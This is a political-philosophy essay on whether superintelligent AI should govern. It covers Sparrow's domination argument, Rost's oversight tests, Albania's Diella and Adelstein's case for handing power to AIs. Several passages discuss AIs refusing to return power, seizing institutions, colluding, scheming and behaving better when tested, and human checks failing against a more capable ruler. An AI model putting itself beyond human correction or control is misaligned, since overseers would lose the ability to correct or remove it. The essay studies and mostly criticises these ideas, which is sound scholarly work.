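Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), argues that a society must treat people as equals in a way that they can recognise. Our own lives tend to shape how we see the common good, so each of us has reason to suspect that other people's decisions favour people like themselves. An equal vote is a form of equal treatment that anyone can see. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, similarly argue that voting makes equality concrete, while an AI that combined everyone's wishes by a process nobody could follow would not. Rost concludes that people might be unable to tell whether a far more capable ruler treated them as equals, even if it did.

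Citizens could check some of the AI's work by comparing hospital waiting times or prison sentences in different districts. But equal treatment does not always mean equal results. Suppose the AI spent twice as much on each pupil in the north as in the south and said that northern children needed more help. To know whether it was treating the regions as equals, citizens would have to judge the children's needs, and the AI is better at that than they are. If they had independent assurance that its judgement was fair, Christiano's objection would be much weaker.

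In *Rule Over None* (2014), Niko Kolodny defends democracy as part of a society in which nobody is subordinate to anyone else. His argument does not depend on what citizens can check. If a general takes power and governs well, his subjects can still complain that they are beneath him. But they are complaining about being subordinate to another person, and an AI may not be a person. Lechterman points out that an AI ruler would not live among us and enjoy the privileges of power as a dictator does, so the argument from social equality may not apply to it.

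It is unclear whether a machine that is not a person could be anyone's superior. The weather has great power over a farmer, but she is not subordinate to it, because it does not give her orders. The AI would give orders. A traffic light does too, yet nobody feels inferior to it, perhaps because its orders come from the council that installed it.

If a few engineers could adjust the AI's decisions, everyone else would be subordinate to them, and Kolodny's objection would apply. It would also apply if the AI were a person, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think future systems could be. The objection fails only if the AI is not a person and nobody has special control over it. People would then have to obey orders that no person gave, but nobody would rank above anybody else.

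Estlund does not think anyone has shown that democracy can spare people from being ruled against their will, a goal he calls a "Holy Grail" of democratic theory. He also doubts that arguments from equality, including those from equal power and from a right against social hierarchy, can support democracy as strongly as its defenders hope. An AI's subjects would have to obey laws they had rejected, as people who lose a vote in a democracy already do.

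### Understanding a law well enough to authorise it

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argued that a government's decisions could become less legitimate even as algorithms improved them. He thought people should be able to take part in public decisions and understand them, and that complex algorithms could make both harder. Governments could keep algorithms out of public decisions, but they would then lose the benefits. They could also use algorithms with safeguards, such as having officials review the output, but the officials might not understand it either. Danaher doubted that either approach would work without sacrificing other things we value. His argument applies more strongly to better systems, since people have more reason to rely on them and may find them harder to follow.

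In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) explains why understanding matters by imagining an AI called Landru, named after a computer that rules a society in *Star Trek*. Politicians begin to adopt Landru's proposals because they are better than their own. Then one politician ignores its advice, with bad results, and angry citizens vote in a referendum to let Landru decide everything. The scenario has some basis in public opinion. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain.

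Landru makes the laws that people would choose if they were fully informed, but Slater thinks something is missing because the people have not authorised those laws. He compares the people to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking her. She can complain even if she would have ordered the same furniture. If she had told the assistant to make such decisions, she would have no complaint, but she still would not have made the decision herself.

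Slater argues that a people is autonomous only if it is responsible for how its life goes, and that it cannot be responsible for decisions it knows nothing about. He thinks autonomy requires more than an occasional say, such as a vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru, but he does not specify how often people would need to vote. Landru would also have to explain its proposals, though only some citizens would need to understand the explanation, since they could explain it to the others.

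Slater's requirement cannot involve very much understanding, because most voters know little about the laws their representatives pass. An AI that explained itself well might then meet it more easily than a parliament does. But Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning from incomprehensible reasoning. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit more crimes, although its maker kept its workings secret. People could have understood those workings if the company had disclosed them. A superintelligent AI might reason in ways that no human could follow even with full access. Any explanation that people understood would leave out some of its real reasons, so they might authorise a simplified account of the law.

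### Authorisation that nobody is qualified to withdraw

Revel and Pénigaud raise a problem that better explanations might not solve. In a democracy, people authorise officials conditionally and can withdraw their support if they think the officials have judged badly. But nobody seems qualified to resist a judgement that everyone regards as superintelligent. Their authorisation would become unconditional, and people would defer blindly. Revel and Pénigaud think this would also damage people's self-respect, which depends partly on seeing themselves as people whose claims count.

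Suppose that an AI and a parliament each consider 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right about 950 of them and the parliament about 800, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 230 questions. The AI will be right about 190 of these and the parliament about 40. A member of parliament who knows only that the two disagree should therefore side with the AI every time. Parliament could do better by learning to recognise the 40 cases, but its members may not have the judgement to do so, in which case it would rarely have a good reason to veto the AI's decisions.

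The people would still have a right to veto the AI's decisions, which would be useful if the AI began to fail in ways that anyone could see. But the veto would give them little protection against mistakes that only the AI could detect.

### Kind owners and their pets

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Steve Wozniak, who later signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, found the idea appealing in 2015 and said people would want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time".

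Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a kind owner's pet is still unfree. He relies on Pettit's account of domination, which is about the power to interfere arbitrarily. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves see those interests. Sparrow's argument can be set out as follows:

1. We should want to be free.
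2. We are free only if nothing dominates us.
3. An agent dominates us if it can interfere in our choices at will, even if it is benevolent and never does so.
4. A friendly superintelligent AI could interfere in our choices at will.
5. We should therefore not want such an AI to exist.

Sparrow defends premise 3 against the objection that an AI that interfered only for our good would leave us free. He replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because his subjects can do as they like only while he lets them. On the republican view, power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that people can demand a justification and stop the ruler if they are not convinced. Even if an AI asked what everyone wanted before it acted, people could not stop it if it ignored their answers.

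Premise 4 might seem false if engineers could guarantee that the AI would never want to harm us. Sparrow admits that such an AI tests the limits of republican ideas about freedom, but he still thinks it would dominate us, because it could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if its design made it unable to want to act against our interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a system with fixed desires would count as an agent. Fixing its desires would also be dangerous if it had the wrong idea of our interests.

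Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. He expects that people would try to please the AI, as dogs do their owners. This describes life under most powerful rulers well. Flattery would be useless with a perfectly impartial AI, but people might not be sure enough of its impartiality to stop flattering it.

### Luck's comparison with God

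Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, tests premise 4 by asking whether Sparrow's reasons for it would also apply to God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Such a God would interfere only for the best, but people could not overthrow him or deal with him as equals. He would still be an agent despite his perfect goodness, just as a decent person is still an agent even though she cannot want to torture a child for fun. Luck finds no difference that would mean the AI dominates us but God does not, so anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God does not exist.

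Luck thinks that someone who does want God to exist should keep premise 4 and reject premise 1. He argues that we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone is still able to stop us when that would be right. He imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might become a threat. In one version, a friendly AI cannot act against our interests, and the attack goes ahead. In another, the AI can act against them and stops us. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the AI dominates us in it. He adds that parents dominate their children, and that children would be worse off if their parents lost that power, but he admits that adults are not vulnerable in the same way.

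A republican could accept the conclusion about God. The writer Christopher Hitchens, who was glad not to believe in God, compared heaven to a "celestial North Korea". Many believers would reply that God has authority over people because he made them, and Locke held that people are God's property for this reason. An AI could not claim authority on this ground, because people would have made it. People who gave an AI power would also be choosing a master for their descendants, whereas nobody chooses whether God exists.

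Luck's story about the aliens shows that we should not want to be free to do absolutely anything. But it justifies only a power to prevent atrocities against others, which is much narrower than a power to make every law. A country may accept that others have the power to stop it from committing genocide without wanting them to set its school curriculum. Sparrow himself allows that people might sometimes have good reason to become an AI's pets, provided they recognise what they are giving up.

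### Checking a ruler that is wiser than its judges

Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler, so people would want to check before they gave it power. Rost's paper, from April 2026, considers a milder arrangement, in which a superintelligent AI has authority over one area of policy and humans can suspend it and must regularly renew its mandate. He assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. He then applies six tests:

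- whether its authority is legitimate
- whether anyone can hold it accountable
- whether people can correct it or shut it down
- whether it avoids dominating them
- whether its power stays within limits
- whether society could cope if it failed

The arrangement fails four of these tests because of the gap in ability itself. Rost thinks better institutions might solve two of the problems. Several AI systems could check one another, so that society did not depend on a single one, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the mandate. Without such limits, legislators who saw how well the AI worked would keep giving it more to do. The other two problems, legitimacy and domination, are harder because existing theories do not explain how to justify a law to people who cannot follow the justification, or how people could contest the decisions of a ruler that far outperforms them.

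Rost also found that the usual safeguards would fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and replace him. Each safeguard can make up for a weakness in another as long as the legislators can judge the bank's work. If they cannot, they will not understand its explanations or know what to ask or when to replace anyone.

People might instead judge the AI by its record. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can find out whether it does without understanding how the authority reaches its decisions. Rost considers this the most promising defence of AI government. But the AI would change society so much that people could not easily tell what would have happened without it, and it might influence the statistics they used to judge it. They would also need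 to know whether those statistics measured what mattered, and they might have to rely on the AI to find out.

Rare disasters also make it hard to rely on an AI's record. Suppose people wanted to be 95% sure that fewer than one in 1,000 of the AI's major decisions would be catastrophic. Even if each decision were a fair and independent test, they would need to see about 3,000 decisions in a row without a catastrophe. If the AI made ten such decisions a year, this would take 300 years.

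Some of the AI's work would be much easier to check. If it designed a vaccine, doctors could test the vaccine in a trial without understanding how the AI designed it. A country cannot test a peace treaty or a new constitution this way.

One could object that Rost takes his tests from democratic theory, so a superior ruler is bound to fail them. He replies that existing unelected institutions get mixed results. Central banks, for example, largely pass the test of accountability, while COMPAS partly fails the test of legitimacy. This shows that being unelected does not guarantee failure, but it does not answer someone who thinks that citizens don't need to understand or control a good ruler, because several of the tests rest on the assumption that they do.

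### What people could still say to a perfect ruler

Suppose people somehow knew that the AI was always right, completely impartial and certain to remain so. Objections about bias, corruption and ignorance would then fail, as Donahue argues. The argument that AI rule must place some people below others would also fail, unless the AI was a person or somebody controlled it.

Other arguments hold only because people could not have this knowledge. If they had it, they could recognise that the AI treated them as equals, which is most of what Christiano asks for. They would not be deferring blindly, and they would have less need to hold the AI accountable. But Rost gives good reasons to doubt that people could ever be so sure. These arguments therefore apply to any AI that people might face, even one that happened to be perfect. Drivers can likewise reasonably refuse to cross a bridge that no engineer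 has inspected, even if it turns out to have been safe.

Sparrow thinks that even an AI ruler certain to remain benevolent would dominate us. His argument is least convincing in this case, because the AI's power to harm us would matter only if it might want to use it, and we would know that it never would. The arguments about authorship are more convincing. The people would not have made their own laws, however good the AI was, and they could take little credit for the justice of their society.

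These arguments allow people to accept the AI's help. The AI could draft every law, and the people would still authorise those laws if they understood the main reasons for them, voted on them regularly and could dismiss the AI. The arguments also do not assume that people decide well, so they would be equally strong against an even better AI. But people who voted down one of the AI's proposals would usually be making a mistake, and if the proposal concerned medicine or war, some citizens might die as a result.

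## Albania's AI minister and AI candidates for office

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI chatbot called Diella would join his cabinet. Diella, whose name means "sun", has the face and voice of a woman in traditional Albanian dress. The Greek news site Reporter.gr reported in *Ράμα* that it would manage and award all public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts.

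Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and corruption in public contracts is one of the main obstacles. Rama's case for Diella resembled the philosophers' case for an AI ruler with no interests of its own. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports that he called Albania "a nation of cousins", where everyone knows someone, and argued that technology has no friends and fears no reprisals. Arise TV's *Albania appoints AI bot Diella as minister to oversee public procurement* notes that the government did not explain how closely people would supervise the system or how they would stop anyone from manipulating it.

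### What the decrees said

Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on the state's online portal. A government web page, reproduced in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, lists 972,000 interactions by September and gives its title as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. The president's decrees did not give it that post. The decree of 12 September, which appointed Rama, made the prime minister responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, in AI World's translation. A second decree, on 15 September, appointed a cabinet of 16, and DW noted that Diella was not on the list.

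Three days later, the government showed parliament a recorded speech in Diella's voice, which included the line that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". The opposition boycotted the vote, and the cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes, according to Semini's *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (2025).

By early 2026 Rama was describing a smaller role for Diella. Digi24 quotes him as saying it would process data quickly but would not govern or take final decisions. If so, officials would still award the tenders, with Diella advising them.

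### The opposition's challenge in court

The opposition Democratic Party asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Its deputies also went to the Constitutional Court. They argued that only parliament can create a ministry, so the president had exceeded his powers, as NOA reported in *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025), and that Diella did not meet the constitution's requirements for a minister.

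The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026), the court did not rule on the merits. The deputies had asked it to review the clauses as general rules, but the clauses only gave a task to one person, Rama. The deputies also could not bring a dispute over institutional powers, because they had not shown that the president had taken any of theirs.

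The court ruled against the deputies but accepted much of their argument. It described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and found that nobody had appointed it to the cabinet. It held that public powers belong to the bodies and officials to whom the law gives them, and that using technology cannot transfer them. An official who uses AI therefore remains responsible for the result. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that institutions must be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

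More strangely, the court held that the requirements for ministers did not apply to Diella because Diella is not a natural person, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Requirements that would disqualify a seventeen-year-old therefore do not apply to a program. The majority could reason this way only because it had decided that Diella was not a minister.

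Two dissenting judges thought the court should have ruled that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility. They also denied that calling Diella a minister was merely a matter of image. They have a good point, because voters who believe that a machine awards the contracts may not know which official to blame, whatever the law says. Diella's appointment as minister remains in force, as Tv Klan reported in *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale "Diella"* (2026).

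### Diella's first year

ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that a year after Rama's announcement, the head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was still in development and its staff had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. It also reports that prosecutors have accused the director of the state agency that built and runs Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group, and that a court has put her under house arrest. According to Digi24, the case also includes allegations that the group kidnapped a businessman to make him withdraw from a tender.

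ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used Diella itself for corruption. There is also no evidence yet that Diella could reduce corruption. Even an AI with no relatives to favor depends on people to choose its data, set its criteria and maintain it. In Albania, those people worked for an agency whose director now faces corruption charges.

In October 2025, Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning AI assistants for the Socialist members of parliament, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* (2025). Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, has sued the government, saying she had agreed to play an online assistant but not a minister, as Shehu reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026).

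### Two men who stood for election with an AI

People have proposed AI politicians since at least 2017, according to Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. Lechterman mentions the chatbot Alisa, which its supporters put forward against Vladimir Putin in 2018, and SAM, a chatbot in New Zealand. Two campaigns got onto the ballot in 2024 because, in each case, a man stood on the AI's behalf.

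Victor Miller, a public library employee, ran for mayor of Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming. He promised that VIC, a chatbot he had built with OpenAI's technology, would make all the decisions, while he attended the meetings and signed the papers. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that a candidate must be a qualified elector, which state law defines as a natural person. Local officials listed Miller on the ballot under his own name. In the August primary he won 327 of 11,036 votes, about 3%, and did not advance to the general election.

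Wyoming's definition of an elector also excludes anyone a court has found mentally incompetent, but an AI would not qualify however competent it was.

In Britain's general election that July, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". His AI avatar talked to voters at any hour and collected their policy ideas. Local volunteers would score the proposals, and Endacott promised to vote in Parliament as they told him. The Electoral Commission said that if he won, Endacott himself would be the member of Parliament. He came last with 179 votes, or 0.3%.

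VIC would have replaced the mayor's judgement with its own, while AI Steve was meant to pass on the judgement of voters. Lechterman thinks that proposals like VIC respond to the faults of human politicians but underestimate the job. In his view, an elected official also has to manage staff and compromise with rivals, which a chatbot could not do without human supervision.

Lechterman says proposals of the second kind treat representation itself as the problem. The physicist César Hidalgo would give every citizen a personal bot to negotiate laws with everyone else's, and the writer Jamie Susskind imagines a government that infers what people want by tracking their purchases, travel and online activity. Lechterman replies that what people do online may reveal their vices better than their values. He adds that both ideas leave little room for public debate, where people sometimes discover that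 what they wanted was a mistake. AI Steve was slightly better in this respect because its volunteers would at least have considered each proposal.

No court could have held either candidate to his promise. If VIC had proposed closing the fire stations, Miller, as mayor, could have refused, and if he had agreed, voters could have removed him. A rule that only natural persons may hold office does not prevent an official from following an AI every time, but it does ensure that a person has the power to stop following it.

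### What surveys have asked

Miller and Endacott received few votes, although IE University found in 2021 that 51% of the Europeans it surveyed supported AI politicians. The researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Someone could agree to this and still want people to hold most of the seats. The national samples were also small, at about 250 people each if divided evenly, which gives a margin of error of around six percentage points per country.

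In a 2019 survey by the same university in eight European countries, only 25% of respondents were in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about the running of their country. Support is unlikely to have doubled in two years, because the question's wording and the list of countries both changed between the surveys. In Britain, which took part both times, about a third of people were in favour each time.

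In a newer survey, from June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in making decisions about how to govern the country, and most chose no role. The question differs too much from IE University's for the two surveys to show a trend, but it made supporting a role for AI easier, because someone who wanted AI only to advise officials could have chosen a small role.

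Elections are a harder test of support than surveys, because voters have to live with the result. But the 2024 votes are poor evidence about AI government in general. Both candidates were little known, and a voter who would welcome an excellent AI mayor might sensibly have rejected that year's chatbots. None of these surveys asked whether people would accept an AI they could never remove.

### Whether people may give their power away

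If a majority wanted an AI to govern, a law reserving office for natural persons would prevent them from having the ruler they preferred. They could argue that a right to hold power is not worth much if they may use it only in ways that others approve of, and that they should be free to give power away as an owner may give away a house.

Voters may not give away or sell their votes. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill argued that we could not blame a man for selling his vote if it belonged to him for his own benefit. He concluded that nobody has a right to power over others for his own sake, and that a voter holds this power in trust for the public. If Mill is right, a 51% majority that permanently installed an AI would be giving away power it did not own. It would also end the political standing of the other 49%, and of children who had never been asked.

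Every law binds people who voted against it, but they can usually campaign to reverse it at the next election. A permanent handoff of power to AI would take that chance away from them and from the winners. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a man may not sell himself into slavery, because freedom does not include being "free not to be free". Germany's 1949 constitution applies a similar idea to a whole people. It forbids any amendment, however large the majority, that would abolish the principle that state authority comes from the people. Its drafters remembered that in 1933 parliament had voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it.

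Giving up power for a time is easier to defend. In 1933 Newfoundland, then a self-governing dominion, was nearly bankrupt, and its legislature voted to suspend self-government. A governor and six commissioners appointed by Britain ruled from 1934 without elections. In a 1948 referendum, about 14% of voters chose to keep the commission. The rest split between restoring self-government and joining Canada, and joining Canada won a second referendum with 52%.

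Newfoundland's experience gives some support to both sides. Its people kept their right to govern themselves even though their legislature had stopped exercising it, and a country in a desperate state may have good reason to let someone else take over. But the government broke its promise to consult voters before the change, and they got their say back only when Britain was ready to give it. Joining Canada also meant giving up some self-government, perhaps for good, but Newfoundlanders could vote for the Canadian parliament that would now make many of their laws, whereas no one would have a vote that counted under a permanent AI ruler.

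A right to hold power therefore seems to include a right to lend it, even to a machine, but not to give it away permanently. This argument doesn't rule out electing an AI as mayor for a four-year term. The better objection is the one the Albanian dissenters made, that somebody must be accountable for what the office does. Voters would also need to know who could alter the mayor between elections. During Miller's campaign, OpenAI shut down a version of VIC for breaking its rules on political campaigning. If he had won, the company could have shut down the city's chief decision-maker without asking anyone in Cheyenne.

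## Proposals to hand decisions and votes to AI systems

Victor Miller asked the voters of Cheyenne to let a chatbot run the city for one term. Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, wants AI systems eventually to make most of the world's high-stakes decisions, and thinks the best future is one in which people no longer do. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), he defends a handoff to AIs that think carefully about moral philosophy and revise their values when they find good reasons to. He worries somewhat about gradual disempowerment, mainly because power might pass to profit-seeking AIs with no moral aims.

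### Virtue, intelligence and speed

Adelstein thinks AI could decide better than people because it could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster. Developers can aim directly at compassion or honesty, whereas evolution shaped people without regard to whether they would be good. He says chatbots already answer high-stakes questions more reasonably than most people would. If Claude, Anthropic's AI model, were coherent enough to be president, he suspects he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. Superintelligent AIs could also solve hard practical problems, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting them on competition. And if technology advanced very quickly, some threats might require faster decisions than any person could make.

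The evidence for virtue is the weakest. A chatbot gives up nothing by recommending honesty. People also give good advice about temptations they later fail to resist, and we often learn about a politician's faults only after he has power to abuse.

Much of Adelstein's case depends on the mistakes people make about who matters. Nearly every past society practised some cruelty that its members thought normal, so he doubts that ours is the exception. He fears most for digital minds, meaning AI systems that have experiences. Even if such minds are probably impossible, he argues, people could make so many of them if they are possible that they account for nearly all of the expected number of future beings with feelings. Human voters might neglect digital minds as they now neglect wild animals.

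He would not hand over power until people have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, either from good behaviour when they had a real chance to misbehave or from research into how they work inside. The AIs should be far more intelligent than people, be very good at philosophy, and have stable preferences, which he says today's systems lack. They should also be willing to change their values for good reasons, so that they do not lock in whatever they happen to value at the time. They should prove themselves at smaller jobs, such as running a company, and then advise people on major decisions for a while before taking those decisions over.

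These conditions are demanding, but somebody would have to enforce them. Adelstein expects that a handoff might happen gradually, as AIs do more and more of the work, but he says some deliberate choices would remain, such as whether to give AIs control of the legal system. That is true, but a country that already depended on AI for most of its work might find it hard to refuse to hand over that control.

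### Whether people would lose their say

Even a benevolent dictatorship by AI would take away people's say. Adelstein replies that keeping people in charge would exclude far more beings, because digital minds could vastly outnumber humans. One of the ways he favours to hand over power is to give digital minds political rights. They would then win elections through their greater numbers, which he thinks would fit the liberal tradition.

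This reply assumes that the AIs who gain power are the same ones who would otherwise have no vote. If a thousand brilliant AIs made all the major decisions for eight billion people and a trillion ordinary digital minds, almost everyone, human or digital, would have no say. If every digital mind had a vote, nobody would be excluded, but the voters might not be wise. A digital mind built to handle insurance claims might be no more interested in moral philosophy than most people are. It is therefore unclear that one arrangement could provide both the wisdom that Adelstein's case for handoff depends on and the broad vote that his answer about exclusion depends on.

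He also proposes a compromise in which people would keep full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, and AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. This is his best reply, because a right to hold power is a claim to share in decisions that bind one's own society, and it is hard to see why that should give people on Earth a right to govern distant galaxies where others will live.

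The agreement would be hard to sustain. In 1868 the United States promised the Sioux a large reservation that included the Black Hills. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills three years later. A virtuous AI would not be greedy, but it might come to believe that the solar system's resources could support far more happiness if people did not control them. It would then keep its promise only if it thought that promises mattered more than the extra happiness, and people might be unable to force it to comply. The compromise also does not address the decisions for which Adelstein thinks speed matters most, because people and AIs would have to make those here, long before anyone reached another star.

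Adelstein's remaining reply is that voting may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions. He points out that we already elect representatives, exclude children from voting, and develop cancer treatments without asking people who know nothing about cancer. These examples give his view only limited support, because voters can dismiss their representatives, children grow up, and patients can refuse treatment. Adelstein admits that the matter is controversial and claims only that his view is plausible.

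If he is right about the value of voting, his first reply becomes weaker, because digital minds would have no complaint about lacking a vote as long as somebody looked after them well. He could answer that people would neglect them, and that his objection is to this neglect. But then the remedy might be laws against neglect, which people could pass without handing over anything else.

### Billions of beings for every lost vote

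Even if people have a claim to share in power, Adelstein thinks the stakes outweigh it. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, though he warns against taking the number literally. He concludes that a handoff could be expected to benefit at least billions of beings for every person who lost a say. He argues that taking away one man's vote would have been worth doing if it would have prevented a war that wiped out a continent.

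Most people would agree about the war, but the example does not show that the man had no right to vote. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, imagined a hiker who survives a blizzard by breaking into a stranger's cabin and burning the furniture. The hiker is right to do this, but he owes the owner for the damage because the cabin was still hers. He also has no right to burn more than he needs or stay longer than he needs to.

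The same limits would apply if enormous stakes justified handing power to AI systems. If a law protecting digital minds would prevent the catastrophe, the stakes would justify that law but not the transfer of every other decision. If only a transfer of power would prevent it, people should get their power back once the danger has passed. Anyone who wants to hand over nearly everything permanently has to show that nothing less would work, or argue separately that people had no right to power in the first place.

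Very large numbers also make the argument less useful than it looks, because they make the choice important without settling which option is better. If a quadrillion beings are at stake, even a tiny improvement in their treatment outweighs all the votes on Earth, but a slightly higher risk of their treatment going wrong would count just as heavily against a handoff.

### Whether people could take power back

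Adelstein and Forethought, the research group where he was a visiting scholar, discussed in a podcast whether to make a handoff reversible or to "tie ourselves to the mast". The phrase comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release.

Adelstein says that an early handoff should ideally be reversible through a legal process something like a constitutional convention. He does not accept that leaving people in charge is always safer, because people have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He writes that it is not obvious that leaving power with people, when it might later pass to AI, is less risky than giving it to AI when it might later pass back.

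People who hold power can give it to AIs whenever they like, but AIs that hold power can refuse to return it. Adelstein himself says that a full handoff would involve giving AIs control of the legal system. A constitutional convention called to remove the AIs from power would then depend on courts that they run.

Adelstein's case against a human veto also makes it difficult for him to support a right to take power back. He compares such a veto to letting a complete amateur overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He adds that an AI's most valuable moral advice would probably be the advice people liked least, since people have already made the changes they find easy. If so, people would be most likely to end the handoff when the AI began to do what he wanted it for. He can keep the handoff reversible only by accepting that people may reverse it for bad reasons.

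The comparison with Odysseus gives little support to an irreversible handoff. He bound only himself, against a temptation he had foreseen, and his crew untied him once the ship was past the danger. A permanent handoff would also bind people not yet born, and they could not reverse it if they changed their minds about what is right.

### Who controls the AI

One of Adelstein's readers raised a more immediate problem in a comment on Forethought's website. States and powerful companies, the reader argued, can rewrite an AI's entire mind, which nobody can yet do to a person. If AIs ran every institution, whoever controlled the AIs would capture them all at once. Giving AIs the vote would be no safer, because the powerful could mass-produce AI voters who would support them.

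At the Putney debates, Maximilian Petty made nearly the same objection to letting servants vote. The remedy for servants and pensioners was a secure income and a secret ballot, so that they could vote as they liked. This remedy would not work for an AI voter, because its owner can change its preferences.

Adelstein's essay proposes two safeguards. Governments could build the ruling AIs together, or at least bar AIs that promote one group's interests from having too much power. They could also require the leading AIs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree on a plan before it took effect, with investigators watching for collusion. Requiring agreement would make a takeover harder, but it would slow decisions, and speed was one of his reasons for handing decisions to AIs.

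Adelstein told the reader that AIs under the sway of giant companies presumably would not be virtuous, and that if they were, it was unclear why their decisions would be bad. The reader answered that a company could build a virtuous AI, wait until it had power and then seize control of it. The reader's argument was stronger, because Adelstein's conditions mostly concern what an AI is like before the handoff. If the chance of such a seizure were 1% a year, it would reach 63% over a century. Human governments also face coups, but a general who seizes the capital still has to persuade thousands of officers and officials to obey him.

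### Whether anyone could check its moral judgement

Adelstein also requires that people be confident in the AI's moral reasoning. But he argues for handoff on the grounds that people reason badly about morality, so it is unclear how they would recognise an AI that reasoned well. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at perhaps 60% that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if it could not, he thinks AIs would probably come closer than people.

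Adelstein suggests that philosophers could grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions. The best AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. This could work if good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce, just as many people who could not write a great novel can enjoy one. But errors could build up. If each generation had a 90% chance of grading the next one reliably, the chance that ten generations in a row did so would be only 35%. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, also doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needed to.

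The follow-up describes another plan, by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematical problems, and then put moral questions to the best performers. Adelstein admits that success in mathematics might not carry over to ethics, because someone who reasons flawlessly from the wrong intuitions may still reach the wrong conclusion. He would be more reassured if different AIs converged on the same answers. Convergence would be weaker evidence if the AIs had all learned from the same human writing, since they might share its mistakes.

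An AI's moral advice could still be useful. People can examine an AI's argument as they would anyone else's, and sometimes it will persuade them. The problem arises when it does not persuade them and they have to obey anyway, because their only reason to think the AI is right would be a test whose answers they could not check.

### Persons that may feel nothing

Adelstein would give AIs power mainly because they would use it better. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe AI systems that could claim a share of power without being better than anyone. These systems would have the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of a good life, the two that Rawls required of a full and equal member of society. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad, which is what most writers on the moral status of AI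 ask about.

A sense of justice involves understanding fair principles, applying them and acting from them. Anyone can test whether an AI understands and applies a principle, but it is harder to tell whether the AI acts from it or merely complies with it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that Rawls drew this distinction to exclude people who are fair only while fairness suits them, so what matters is whether the commitment is reliable. Researchers could place an AI in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, and see whether it applied the same principles in both. This would be harder with a person, although an AI might realise it was being tested and behave better than usual.

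A conception of the good is a view of what makes one's life worthwhile, including one's attachments to others. It need not mention pleasant feelings, since an artist may care about her work but not about her own happiness. An AI might similarly aim to make scientific discoveries, and it could succeed or fail. One could object that nothing can go well or badly for a system that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that this assumes one disputed theory of well-being, whereas Rawls wanted political principles that people with very different philosophies could share. He also held that the strength of citizens' feelings does not determine the weight of their claims.

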